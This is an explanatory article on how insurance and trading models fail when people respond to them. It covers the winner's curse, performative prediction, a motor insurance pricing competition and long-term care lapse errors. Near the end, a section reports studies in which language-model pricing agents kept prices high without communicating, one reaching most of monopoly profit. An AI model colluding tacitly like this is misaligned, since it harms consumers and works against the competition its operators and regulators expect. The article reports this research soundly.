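# How actuaries and quantitative traders build models that markets respond to, and how their forecasts compare with public ones

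## What actuaries and quantitative traders predict, and how their models change it

Actuaries estimate the cost of uncertain future events, mostly for insurers and pension funds. They forecast, for example, how many policyholders will crash a car, fall ill or die next year, and what the company will have to pay. Quantitative traders use statistical models to forecast the prices of shares, bonds and other assets, and buy and sell accordingly. Both fit their models to past data and then stake money on them, which gives other people a reason to respond. Customers compare quotes, rivals copy a profitable trade, and the trader's own orders move the price. A model is under adversarial conditions when other people gain from its errors and change their behaviour in response to it. Under these conditions, a model that fitted past data very well can fail even if there was no mistake in the statistics.

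### What an actuary estimates

An insurer has to name its price before it knows what a policy will cost. For motor or household cover the actuary usually splits the unknown cost in two: claim frequency, the number of claims per policy per year, and claim severity, the average size of a claim. Then

expected claims = expected frequency × expected severity.

The formula assumes that frequency and severity are independent. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) describes modeling the two separately as the usual strategy of property and casualty insurers. They model the number of claims with a count distribution such as the Poisson, and the size of claims with a skewed distribution such as the gamma, which allows for a few very large losses.

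Customers differ, so the estimate has to differ between them, and the standard tool for this is the generalised linear model. Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, set it out for practising actuaries. The actuary picks characteristics x₁ to xₚ, such as the driver's age and the type of vehicle, and software finds the coefficients b₀ to bₚ that best fit past claims in the equation

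ln(μ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ,

where μ is the expected frequency (or severity) for that customer. Taking exponentials of both sides turns the sum into a product, so that each characteristic multiplies a base rate by some factor. Chalk, Deacon and colleagues (2025), in *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*, simulate a motor portfolio on these lines. The base frequency is 5% a year, and the factor for a 17-year-old man is 4.65, which makes 23.25%; for a 17-year-old woman the factor is 2.55, which makes 12.75%. If the average claim cost $4,000 (an invented figure), the young man's expected claims would come to $930 a year.

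Such models predict poorly when data are thin. Chalk and colleagues imagine a car so rare that only ten are on the road, each with a different insurer, and one of the ten has an accident during the year. If each insurer gives the car its own coefficient, its model will exactly reproduce its own experience, so nine insurers will predict a claim frequency of 0% and the tenth will predict 100%. The average of the ten predictions is correct, but nine insurers would charge nothing for the insurance and the tenth would charge far too much.

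Actuaries have long predicted a group's claims by combining its own claims experience with the average of all groups. The weight they give the group's own experience is called its credibility, and its most common form is n/(n+k). The amount of experience the group has, for instance in car-years, is n, and k is the ratio of the random variation within groups to the true variation between them. Suppose k is 400 and the average claim frequency over all groups is 5%. A group with 100 car-years and 10 claims has a frequency of 10% and a weight of 100/500, or 0.2, so the estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%. With 3,600 car-years and the same 10% frequency, the weight rises to 0.9 and the estimate to 9.5%. With only one car-year, the weight is 1/401, so the estimate is about 5.2% if there was a claim and 5.0% if there wasn't.

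Modern software can do something similar inside the generalised linear model. In the ridge regression that Chalk and colleagues describe, the program maximises the fit to past claims minus a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty keeps a coefficient close to zero, and the group's price close to the average, unless there are enough data to move them.

The insurer adds a loading to expected claims to cover expenses, risk and profit. If the young man's premium is $1,240 and the loading is $310, the insurer expects to pay $930 in claims, a loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) of 75%. If his true expected claims were a third higher than estimated, they would use up the whole loading and leave nothing for expenses or profit.

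### What a trader forecasts

Just as actuaries predict expected claims, traders predict an asset's expected return, the percentage by which they expect its price to change over the next minute, day or month. They base this forecast on signals, which are quantities they can observe now that have preceded higher or lower returns in the past, such as a recent fall in the price. These signals are weak. *Algometrics* (Marc Schmitt, 2026), a theoretical paper on forecasting in markets where algorithms trade, describes financial markets as noisy and only weakly predictable. This is part of their appeal for machine learning, because a large model may combine many weak signals that a small one would miss.

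A weak signal can still be worth a good deal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the signal correctly predicts the direction of a share's next daily move 51 times in 100, and the share moves up or down by 1% each day. The trader buys when the signal points up and sells short when it points down (borrows the share and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less). The average gain per bet is 0.02%, with a standard deviation of 1%.

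Traders judge such a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. Ignoring the risk-free rate, a year of 252 daily bets on one share has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.3, which is too low to distinguish from luck without many years of data. Spreading the same capital over a hundred shares whose forecast errors are independent raises the ratio to about 3.2, because total gains grow in proportion to the number of bets while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. If all hundred errors were identical, the ratio would still be about 0.3.

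The portfolio of a hundred shares would earn about 5% a year with a standard deviation of 1.6%. This return is very steady but small, so traders of weak signals use leverage, holding positions several times the size of their own capital. At a leverage of five, the return becomes 25% and the standard deviation 8%. The Sharpe ratio stays the same, apart from the cost of borrowing, but a 4% fall in the value of the positions now costs the trader a fifth of their capital.

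Traders look for alpha, which is return beyond what exposure to known market risks explains. They look for it first in a backtest, a simulation of the trading rule on past data. In the example, the margin is so small that a cost of 0.02% per bet would wipe out the entire profit, and a backtest cannot directly show how far the trader's own orders would have moved the price.

### How a forecast can alter what it forecasts

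A forecast of rain does not change the chance of rain, but a forecast of a social event can change the event. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how the economist Oskar Morgenstern drew this contrast in 1928. He concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with statistics and economic theory alone, since any forecast with enough authority would set off activity that changed the outcome. The paper's own example is a traffic service whose prediction of an empty road leads drivers to fill it. *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) uses astronomy as an example of a field where predictions don't affect the outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) counts climate forecasts among those that do, because governments make policy on them and the policy affects later weather, but a weather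 forecast for the next few days does not have this effect.

An insurer or trading firm may keep its forecast secret, but others can see the prices or orders it bases on that forecast. In insurance, the response comes mainly from customers. Adverse selection means that people who know they are bad risks accept offers more often than others do, so the insurer's customers are riskier than the population its actuaries studied. The winner's curse arises from the insurer's own mistakes, because a customer who takes the cheapest of several quotes tends to end up with the company that underestimated the cost most. People also change their behaviour to suit the tariff. Chalk and colleagues mention discounts that may have to become surcharges once policyholders learn to game them.

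Traders' own orders move prices against them, an effect called price impact. A large purchase, for example, drives up the price before the trader has finished buying. Crowding occurs when rivals find the same signal and take similar positions, so that one investor's sales hurt the rest.

Competition also distorts a firm's data, because the firm sees outcomes only for the customers it wins. Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2021), in *Competing AI*, simulated machine learning models competing for users. Each user chose one model, favoring those that predicted that user correctly, and only the chosen model received the user's data for further training. When users were well informed, models that had started out almost alike became different. In a data set of five hand postures, each of four neural networks became good at one or two postures and poor at the rest. The competing models were less accurate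 over the whole population than models trained on the same number of random users. The simulations used benchmark data and did not include prices, but an insurer whose tariff happens to attract older drivers will similarly learn about older drivers.

### Historical error and deployment error

Schmitt describes all these effects with two kinds of prediction error. A model's historical error is its error on past data that it did not influence. Its deployment error is its error once someone acts on its predictions and those actions change the outcomes. (Schmitt uses "risk" instead of "error".) Backtests and actuaries' tests on old claims estimate historical error, but the money a firm makes or loses depends on deployment error.

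One might hope to work out the deployment error from a long enough record of the past. Schmitt proves that in general this cannot work, with a model of a single line:

outcome = μ(H) + βA + noise.

Suppose the outcome is μ(H) + βA plus noise, where H is what the forecaster knows beforehand, μ(H) is the expected outcome if nobody acts on the forecast, A is the action the firm takes, and β is the effect of one unit of action on the outcome. The firm was not yet acting when the historical data were collected, so A was always zero. Every value of β therefore produces the same history, and more of this data would not help the firm estimate β. But β affects the forecast's accuracy once the firm acts on it. For example, suppose μ(H) = H, H has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.25, and the firm forecasts H and takes an action equal to its forecast. The mean squared error in deployment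 is then β² + 0.25, which is 0.25 if β is 0 and 1.25, five times as large, if β is −1.

Some backtests are still reliable despite this result. Schmitt also proves a bound on the gap between the two errors, and the bound depends on how strongly outcomes respond to actions and how large the actions are. A small fund trading in a deep market can therefore rely on past data even if its model is very elaborate, but a fund that trades a lot of capital cannot, even if its model is crude. A firm that has already been trading has records of how the market responded to its trades, but these may be a poor guide to how it would respond to larger ones.

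Actuaries commonly test a pricing model by cross-validation. They fit it on part of the past data, measure the error on the part they left out, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Chalk and colleagues explain that this can miss a badly wrong price for a small segment, because the test averages over all policies. Suppose that 1% of policies cost twice what the model predicts. Total claims run only 1% over the estimate, which is easy to miss. But the low price can attract more people from that segment, and if they come to make up a fifth of the customers, claims run 20% over. Chalk and colleagues advise comparing proposed prices with competitors' in each segment and watching the mix of customers closely after every rate change.

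Feedback can also reverse the ranking of two models, so that the firm picks the wrong one. Schmitt's example has an outcome that, left alone, equals H plus noise of variance 0.25, where H again has variance 1. The forecast is cH. The forecaster who sets c to 1 takes the signal at face value, and one who sets c to 0.25 discounts it heavily. On past data the error is (c − 1)² + 0.25, so c = 1 is the best possible choice, with 0.25, and c = 0.25 does much worse, with 0.81. Now traders act on the forecast. The letter α stands for how heavily they do so, and γ for how strongly their trading pushes the outcome the other way, so that the outcome becomes H − γαcH plus noise. The deployment error is

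(c(1 + γα) − 1)² + 0.25.

With γ at 1.35, the two forecasts compare as follows.

| Weight of trading on the forecast (α) | Error of the full forecast (c = 1) | Error of the cautious forecast (c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (past data) | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 1.42 | 0.48 |

At α = 0.8, the traders who follow the full forecast push the outcome to −0.08H. Their orders slightly reverse the pattern, so anyone who bought on the signal would lose on average. The cautious forecast leads to less trading, and the outcome moves towards it, to 0.73H. These numbers are illustrative. Schmitt chose the value of γ, used no market data, and states that the example is not a model of any real market. The example shows that a reversal is possible and that it happens here once γα exceeds 0.6. Evidence from trading would be needed to tell whether any actual strategy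 has reached such a level.

### The Lucas critique and performative prediction

Economists found the same problem in models of whole economies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the use of forecasting models to predict the effects of a change in government policy. He argued that the coefficients of such models summarise people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes the coefficients.

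Lucas's best-known example is the relation between inflation and output. In his small model, sellers see the price of their own goods at once but have to guess the general level of prices. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller mistakes part of the rise for extra demand for their own goods and produces more. As long as average inflation stays the same, the data show a steady relation between inflation and output, and forecasters can use it successfully. But if a government permanently raises inflation to increase output, sellers come to expect the higher rate and the extra output disappears. Lucas stressed that the good short-term record of these models was no evidence for their policy predictions. This is the same gap between historical and deployment error, with the government's policy in place of the insurer's price or the trader's order. Economists have since argued over how often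 the effect is large enough to matter in practice.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954 that a published forecast can come true even though it influences the outcome. If the outcome depends on the forecast without sudden jumps, and both lie within fixed limits, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. Schmitt's example contains such a forecast. With γα at 1.08, a forecaster who sets c to 1/2.08, or about 0.48, causes an expected outcome of 0.48H, and the error returns to 0.25, which is pure noise. But finding that value of c requires knowing γα, which past data do not contain.

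In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning as performative prediction. In their framework the distribution of the data depends on which model is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish stable models from optimal ones. A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so refitting it on fresh data changes nothing. An optimal model has the lowest error after deployment of all the available models. The two can differ, and a firm using a stable model sees nothing in its own data to suggest that a better one exists. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which someone fits a model, the data shift in response, and the fitting starts again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this refitting converges to a stable model if the loss function has the right curvature and the data shift little enough in response to each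 change in the model. Otherwise it may never converge.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* reports that forecasters can always efficiently find predictions that influence outcomes and still pass strict tests of accuracy, but that such predictions are not always desirable. An insurer could predict claims perfectly after raising its prices so high that it had hardly any customers left, all of them the worst risks.

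### Varying one's own actions

Lucas thought that governments could avoid the problem by announcing their rules and keeping to them, because people's responses would then become regular enough to estimate. A trading firm that did the same would make it easier for others to trade against it.

Schmitt's remedy is for the firm to vary its own actions at random and measure the response. A firm that always trades in strict proportion to its forecast cannot separate the effect of its trades from the effect of whatever the forecast detected, because the two always move together. In the example above, a trader with the full forecast at α = 0.8 sees outcomes of −0.08H and might conclude that the signal never had any predictive value. If the same trader stays out of the market on randomly chosen days, the outcome on those days is H, and the difference of 1.08H is the effect of the trading. Schmitt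 proves that with this random variation an ordinary regression recovers the effect, and that the uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. The firm can create the variation by splitting orders at random, or by introducing a model to some accounts or customers before others.

The proof assumes that the response is immediate and proportional to the action. In real markets price impact grows more slowly than the size of the order, and Schmitt shows that this biases the estimate. A more serious limit is that a trader who stays out for a day learns the whole effect of trading on the signal only if no one else trades on it. Rivals who hold the same positions go on trading, and the experiment doesn't measure their effect. Insurers may not be legally allowed to charge similar customers different prices at random, and Schmitt recommends such tests only where they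 are legal and ethical. An insurer that offered random discounts would see within weeks who bought the policy, but those buyers' claims would take a year or more to come in.

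## Motor insurance: pricing models that compete for the same customers

Motor policies from different insurers are much alike, so a driver who compares quotes has little reason to pay more than the lowest price. This makes motor insurers especially vulnerable to the winner's curse.

### The size of the winner's curse

Suppose ten insurers quote for a driver whose claims will cost 100 on average. Their estimates of this cost are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10. If every insurer charges exactly what it estimates and the driver takes the lowest price, the driver pays 84.6 on average, because the lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true cost. The insurer that sells the policy therefore loses about 15 on average, even though the estimates have no overall bias.

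They would all break even if each multiplied its estimate by 1.18, because 84.6 × 1.18 is 100. This loading pays for no expenses and yields no profit. It only cancels the effect of the driver's choice, and the driver still pays 100 on average. The loading that insurers need rises with the number of quotes and with the size of their errors:

| Insurers quoting | Loading if the standard deviation is 5 | If it is 10 | If it is 20 |
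|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| 5 | 6% | 13% | 30% |
| 10 | 8% | 18% | 44% |
| 50 | 13% | 29% | 82% |

An insurer's sales change greatly if it departs from the common loading. If nine of the ten insurers add 18% and the tenth adds nothing, the tenth sells to about 53% of drivers and loses about 6 on each. If it adds 30% instead, it sells to about 2% and makes about 2 on each. Rapid growth in such a market is therefore a sign that an insurer is charging too little.

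The standard deviation in this calculation measures uncertainty about a driver's average cost, not the much larger uncertainty about whether that driver will crash this year. An insurer that knew a driver had a 10% chance of a 1,000 claim would face a standard deviation of 300 in that driver's claims but no winner's curse. Errors that all the insurers share don't add to the winner's curse either, because they move every quote together. If half the variance of each insurer's error were common to all ten, perhaps because they used similar data and methods, the loading they need would fall from 18% to 12%. But a shared underestimate of costs makes every insurer lose money at the same time.

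### The Insurance Pricing Game

In early 2021 a competition put real pricing models into a market of this kind. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Actuarial Organizations Launch a Global Data Science Competition* lists the organisers as Imperial College London, the Université du Québec à Montréal and actuarial bodies in the US, Britain, Singapore and Australia. Prizes for this and a second contest totalled $12,000. Alfarzan, who ran the game, counted more than 1,300 sign-ups while it was under way, though about 80% of those who signed up never played.

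Players received about 228,000 rows of historical motor data, covering some 57,000 policies over four years. Each row gave the driver's age and sex, the car's weight, value and top speed, the size of the town, the level of cover, the no-claims discount and the year's claims, which averaged about €114. Each player submitted a program that estimated the claims on any policy and set a premium for it. The organisers ranked the estimates by root mean squared error and the premiums by profit.

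To compute profit, the organisers placed each model in many markets of ten models. The model with the cheapest premium won the policy and paid that policyholder's actual claims. The organisers confirmed in *Can you clarify what the markets and the participation rates are?* that every market offered the same policies and only the nine rivals changed. A player who underpriced a driver with a huge claim would therefore pay that claim repeatedly. A model also had to win at least one policy in 5% of its markets, and its premiums had to cover total claims on the training data.

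In the first round of scoring, the nine rivals were drawn at random from all the entries. In the second round they came from the top tenth of the first round, and profit in these tougher markets decided the ranking. At first the organisers ran thousands of simulated markets. From week 6 they calculated the results directly, since they knew every price and could work out each quote's chance of being the cheapest of ten, as Alfarzan explains in the forum thread *Weekly Feedback // Evaluation clarification?*. In the first round, a quote lower than 90% of the others would win about 39% of its markets (0.9⁹), while a median quote would win about 0.2% (0.5⁹).

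The game ran for ten weekly rounds and a final. Each week players learned their profit and market share, but never the result for an individual policy. They also saw a table of their quotes, grouped by how often the quotes had won, and plots of profit against market share over a sample of markets. In *Description of weekly feedback* the organisers suggested that a player whose profit rose with market share might have room to cut prices. One player disagreed, arguing that in a market with weak rivals, who charge good drivers too much, a sensible model wins many good drivers and makes money on them, and a price cut would only reduce its profit.

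Large claims dominated the early weeks, so from week 6 the organisers capped every claim at €50,000 and roughly tripled the number of policies, as described in *Re-insurance and bigger markets!* The final used 100,000 policies from a fifth year. Somewhat more than half of these policyholders were already in the training data, but the final data set gave only the fifth year's row for each. Players who expected to find past claims there and hadn't stored them in their submission lost some of their best predictors.

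### Accuracy and loadings

The most accurate models did not make the most money. In week 6 a player observed that nobody in the top 20 for accuracy had made a profit, and the winner of week 5 ranked about 110th for accuracy. Good estimates can still be valuable, because other factors better explain these results. Several players thought that the leaders in accuracy were charging premiums close to their estimates, which loses money among ten competitors. Edwin Graham, who finished third, pointed out that squared error depends heavily on a few very large claims. These are mostly random, so a high accuracy ranking was partly luck.

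Players spent weeks learning how large a loading they needed. In *You are probably wondering how much profit loading to select?* one of them put ten models into a simulated market and looked for the smallest common loading at which all ten made a profit, a stricter test than breaking even on average. Over five random splits of the data, that loading ranged from 25% to 41%. Another player borrowed a formula from auction theory that gave 10/9, a loading of 11%. In the example with a standard deviation of 10, that would lose about 6 on every policy sold. Alfarzan thought that margins ought to fall to zero where the cheapest quote always wins. That would be right if all the models estimated the same cost for each driver, but another player replied that they didn't.

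The player who published the range of 25% to 41% also changed the market. Others joked that the range might become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and at least one team later credited it for the loading they chose. The player who published it settled on about 23%.

### Pricing the winner's curse

The clearest sign of the winner's curse comes from an entrant who was testing how demand depended on price. This entrant charged effectively random margins between 1% and 100%, set by the cents in the estimated claim, so an estimate of €92.12 got a margin of 12%. In week 8, the quotes that often won had an average premium of 92.9 and lost 24.2 per policy, while those that sometimes won had an average premium of 132 and gained 1.9 per policy.

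The random margins explain part of this gap, since a quote with a small margin is more likely to win and earns less when it does. But even the smallest margin was 1%, so the entrant would have made a small profit if its estimates had been right on average for the drivers it won. It made a loss, so its estimates for those drivers were too low, either because of the winner's curse or because claims that week were high by chance. Chance is hard to rule out, because Alfarzan put the typical error of the best claims models at about 500 per policy, which would give an average over 1,000 policies a standard error of about 16.

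The runner-up, who posted as glep, wrote in *2nd place solution* that the usual statistical methods were too cautious about car models and charged too little for the worst ones. Around week 7, glep stopped trying to estimate every risk well and concentrated on not underpricing any. For each car model and each town, glep compared actual claims with predicted claims, then raised the price by the full difference if actual claims were higher but gave no discount if they were lower.

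Credibility weighting would have moved the estimate only part of the way towards the group's own claim frequency, whether that was above or below average. In the earlier example of a group with 100 car-years and ten claims, against an average frequency of 5%, it gave 6%, while glep's rule gives 10%. If the group had no claims, credibility weighting would give 4% and glep's rule 5%. Glep's estimates are too high on average, but overcharging was much less costly than undercharging in this game, because drivers bought from someone else if glep's price was too high and became glep's customers if it was too low.

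The higher prices kept glep out of part of the market, so glep cut the margin on all other customers. glep reports in *pricing_game_submit* that this gave a market share of 19% and a profit of 90,108, second among more than 200 teams.

Other players tried to measure their own uncertainty. One, in *It's (almost) over! sharing approaches*, fitted many versions of the model to different parts of the data and charged more where the versions disagreed, citing the winner's curse. That disagreement is the right thing to charge for. The eventual winner had tried something similar in weeks 6 and 7, setting the price at 1.15 times the expected claim plus 0.01 times the claim's standard deviation, and reported in *Uncertainty quantification type models* that the result was "quite bad". That formula charged for the randomness of claims, which is large even when the insurer knows the average cost perfectly.

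The winner, davidlkl, then switched to a simpler method. A combination of seven models estimated the claims, and another model flagged policies likely to produce a claim of more than 3,000. The premium was 1.15 times the estimate plus 5, or twice the estimate plus 5 for a flagged policy. Because most premiums were small, this came to a loading of about 22%. For the final, davidlkl added each driver's claims history and cut the loading by 1%. According to glep, davidlkl made more profit than the second and third teams together.

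### Moving prices and luck

Another entrant varied its prices deliberately, as Schmitt recommends, to measure how customers respond. It varied them by the car's fuel, which matters little to claims and which every rival would probably price correctly. In week 9 it raised prices for diesel cars by 10% and left petrol cars alone, and in week 10 it did the reverse, cutting diesel prices. The difference in sales between the two fuels gave a price elasticity above 15, meaning that a 1% price rise cuts sales by more than 15%. At an elasticity of 15, a 10% increase leaves an insurer with about a quarter of its sales. The simple market of ten insurers behaves in much the same way. Raising a loading from 18% to 30% increases the price by 10% and cuts sales from 10% of drivers to about 2%.

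The same experiment also showed the limit of the method, because the entrant's accurate picture of the market went out of date when rivals changed their prices. Between weeks 9 and 10, those prices moved by about 7%. At that elasticity, such a move can nearly triple an insurer's sales or cut them by almost two-thirds. The entrant chose a flat margin of 25%, which it said was a random pick.

Luck also played a large part in the results. The model that won week 5 had 13% of the market. Its owner left it unchanged for week 6, and it finished 63rd after taking up to three claims at the €50,000 cap in many of its markets. After one of the later weekly rounds, Graham noted that no team's total profit was larger than one maximum-size claim. The random margins also reached the top three twice.

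The final was larger, so its results were steadier, but chance still had a large effect. The runner-up's 19% share came to about 19,000 policies, so its profit of €90,108 was about €4.70 per policy. With a typical error of €500 per policy, chance could have moved the total by about €69,000 in either direction (one standard deviation). The game is good evidence that teams with small loadings lost money, because this happened to many teams week after week, but it is weak evidence that the second-placed strategy was better than the tenth.

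*Game on*, by de Oyarbide, describes a smaller game that addresses this difficulty, a 2022 competition in Saudi Arabia in which nine teams of actuaries repriced a loss-making motor portfolio while keeping at least 80% of its customers. The data were artificial, so the organisers could generate new claims as often as they liked to check whether the winners had been lucky. The winning team, which kept 80.5% of its customers and made 3.15 million riyals, also had the highest and least variable expected profit, so its win was not luck. Here too, accurate models did not guarantee high profit, since the two teams with the most accurate claims models did not come near the top. However, a formula decided which customers left.

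### Real motor markets

Price comparison websites bring the real market closer to the game by showing drivers more quotes. With a standard deviation of 10, moving from two quotes to ten raises the loading insurers need from 6% to 18%. An insurer that kept its old loading would sell more policies and lose money on them.

AI agents may take this further. Samiksha Padiyar's article in Actuarial Review (2026) describes agents that compare insurers for a customer, optimise the quotes and challenge claims decisions. An agent that collected fifty quotes would raise the necessary loading to 29%. One that tried several truthful descriptions of the same driver with one insurer would also be looking for errors in that insurer's tariff.

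Insurers outside the game have protections that the players lacked. Many policyholders renew without comparing prices, so an insurer could sell to new customers at a loss and recover it when they renewed. The Financial Conduct Authority's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021) bars UK home and motor insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than they would quote an equivalent new one. The rule took effect in January 2022, and firms must attest that they comply. A UK insurer now has to come closer to covering its costs with each first quote, as the players did.

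Other differences make the game a poor guide to real tariffs. Several players avoided certain drivers by multiplying those drivers' prices by ten. In *legal ethical aspects and other obligation*, players doubted that this would be acceptable in practice, and one added that an insurer with a 0.01% market share could not cover its expenses. Insurers also have to explain price increases to customers. One entrant who had worked in motor pricing said real insurers have one advantage, which is that they quickly see how many people in each segment accept their quotes. But a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether the segment is profitable.

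During the pandemic, insurers made a shared pricing error, the kind that can hurt all of them without any being unlucky. De Oyarbide gives figures for Saudi Arabia, where people drove less in 2020, claims fell, and insurers offered discounts of 30% to 40% just as comparison websites were changing the market. The market's loss ratio still improved from 73.1% to 66.6%. Claim frequencies had returned to their old level by the end of 2020, but most insurers kept offering the low prices. In 2021 the loss ratio rose to 82.5% and underwriting profits fell by 78%.

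A model fitted to 2020 data would have had a small historical error and a large deployment error. The players' experience suggests one reason why even companies that saw the problem were slow to correct it. If customers are as sensitive to price as they were in the game, an insurer that is the only one to return to adequate prices loses most of its business and keeps only the drivers whom its rivals priced even higher.

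Results also differed widely between UK motor insurers. The combined ratio is claims and expenses divided by premiums, so anything above 100% is an underwriting loss. Insurance Times reports that XL Catlin's was 117% in 2020, down from 163% in 2019, while Allianz's was 92% over the three years to the end of 2020. Much of XL Catlin's improvement came from business transferred from other companies in its group, so it is weak evidence about its pricing models.

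### Language models that set prices

In the game, people chose the formula each team used to set its prices. Companies have begun to let software set prices on its own, and researchers worry more that it will keep prices high than that it will ruin rivals by undercutting them.

Older pricing algorithms use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different prices and returns to the profitable ones. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran several such programs against each other in a simulated market where the cheaper seller took every customer. Most ended up pricing near cost, but those that learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 rounds to get there. An insurer would find this harder because its claims take so long to come in. Some entrants in the Insurance Pricing Game tried reinforcement learning,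 but none of the top three teams described using it for their prices.

Bichler and colleagues then had language models set the prices, and the results depended on the setup. Models that received the full history of their rival's prices and set a price every round kept prices high, leaving consumers with only 15% of the possible gains from trade. When the models received only a summary of their own results and revised their prices every 25 or 50 rounds, competition drove prices down and consumers got 95% of the gains.

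Profits also depend on which model sets the prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four models in a market of four sellers with slightly different products. Each seller had a cost of 1.00, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The models were not told to cooperate and could not communicate. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competitors. The figure was 72% with Google's Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek's model. OpenAI's GPT captured none of it, because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level. In mixed markets, the models that raised prices profited least, since the others charged a few cents less and took the customers. Lee used each company's cheapest model with its reasoning turned down as far as possible, so stronger models may behave differently.

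Neither experiment required sellers to estimate what each customer would cost, which is the defining difficulty of insurance. The instructions in Lee's market told every seller the cost, which was the same for every customer. No seller could therefore win customers by underestimating their cost (the winner's curse), and no customer was a worse risk than another. The sellers also saw all their rivals' prices in every round. Motor insurers can collect rivals' quotes from comparison websites, but each quote applies to one kind of driver, and most drivers buy once a year.

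The finding that pricing software can hold prices up without any agreement between its owners does carry over. Lee also cites evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. In insurance this would be hard to recognise from prices alone, because insurers that are only breaking even also charge well above their own estimates. The claims on the policies they sell would distinguish the two cases. In the example of ten insurers, an 18% loading leaves claims equal to premiums, before expenses. If software were holding prices up, claims would fall well short of premiums year after year.

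## Long-term care insurance: policyholders who did not behave as assumed

Long-term care insurance in the US pays for a nursing home, an assisted-living facility or paid help at home when someone has dementia or can no longer manage everyday tasks such as washing and dressing. An insurer may have to wait twenty years to find out whether it charged enough for this cover, compared with a year or two for motor insurance. Aizawa and Ko (2023), in *Dynamic Pricing Regulation and Welfare in Insurance Markets*, report that the average buyer is 61 and that most people do not use the insurance until they turn 80.

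The insurer sets a buyer's premium by age at purchase and intends it to stay the same for life, so it collects more than it needs in the early years and invests the difference as a reserve. It cannot raise one customer's premium because they fall ill, but it can ask state regulators to let it raise premiums for everyone with the same type of policy. GAO's *Long-Term Care Insurance* (2008), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, lists the main forecasts behind the premium as the return on the reserve, mortality, morbidity (how many policyholders will need care, and how much) and lapses (how many will stop paying and give up their policies).

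### Premiums that quitters leave behind

Someone who gives up a typical long-term care policy gets nothing back, and the reserve built from their premiums helps pay other people's claims. The American Academy of Actuaries therefore calls the product lapse-supported in *Long-Term Care Insurance* (2019). An insurer that expects many policyholders to quit can charge everyone less, but it loses money if they stay.

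Small differences in the annual lapse rate have a large effect over such a long time. If 5% of policies lapse each year, 36% (0.95²⁰) remain after 20 years. If 1% lapse, 82% remain, so 2.3 times as many people can claim, leaving deaths aside.

For those who stay, lapses work like extra interest. If the reserve earns a return i and a fraction l of policyholders quit each year, the money behind each remaining policy grows by a factor of (1 + i)/(1 − l). With a return of 6.4% and lapses of 5%, that is 1.064/0.95, or 12% a year. Imagine that every policy still in force after 20 years then costs the insurer $100,000, and that nobody dies or claims before that. The insurer would need these annual premiums:

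| Lapses per year | Return of 6.4% | Return of 4.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,239 | $1,567 |
| 1% | $2,155 | $2,669 |

An insurer that expected 5% of policyholders to drop their coverage each year, when only 1% did, should have charged 74% more. If it overestimated its investment return by 1.8 percentage points, it should have charged 26% more, and if it made both mistakes, 115% more.

### Assumed and actual lapses

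In the late 1980s many insurers assumed that at least 10% of policies would lapse every year, according to the actuary Trapnell (1989) in *Need for reduced paid-up nonforfeiture values in long-term-care insurance policies*. Trapnell calculated that at this rate only 7% of people who bought at 65 would still have their policy at 85, or 4% after allowing for deaths. If nobody lapsed, 52% would still be alive and insured at 85.

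Insurers had taken the lapse rate from other products they sold to the elderly, mainly Medigap, which covers costs that the public Medicare programme leaves to the patient. Medigap customers often switch or quit, but they have little reserve to lose, while a long-term care policyholder who quits after ten years loses a lot.

GAO's *Long-Term Care Insurance* (1993) compared forecasts with results at five insurers with more than half of the individual policy market between them. On average, they expected 19.4% of policies to lapse in the first year and about half within five years. The actual first-year rate was 14.6%, and one insurer's forecast was 10 points too high. A preliminary industry survey that GAO cites found that 44% of people who ended a policy had replaced it, about half of them with a policy from the same company, so these lapses often moved the risk to a competitor.

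Lapses then fell far below anything in those forecasts. *U.S. Long-Term Care Insurance Persistency* (Ho, 2016) reports that lapses on individual policies averaged 2.7% a year in 2005–2007 and 2.0% in 2008–2011. Part of that fall came from policies getting older, since people are most likely to quit in the first few years. But the rate for older policies was also low, around 1.5% for individual and group policies combined. Even this is probably too high, because some insurers recorded deaths as lapses. *Individual Long-Term Care Policy Persistency* (Shaughnessy and Tewksbury, 2021) reports signs of the same mistake in later data, especially in the earlier years of that data.

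Lapses were one of four errors, all of which moved costs in the same direction. *Long-Term Care Insurance* (Eaton, 2016) collects the assumptions that insurers used for new policies in three different years. The lapse rate is for later policy years, and the illness row gives expected claim costs at age 90.

| Assumption | 2000 | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Death rates | baseline | 10% lower | 28% lower |
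| Illness | baseline | 15% higher | 45% higher |
| Return on reserve | 6.4% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Average premium | baseline | 25% higher | 115% higher |

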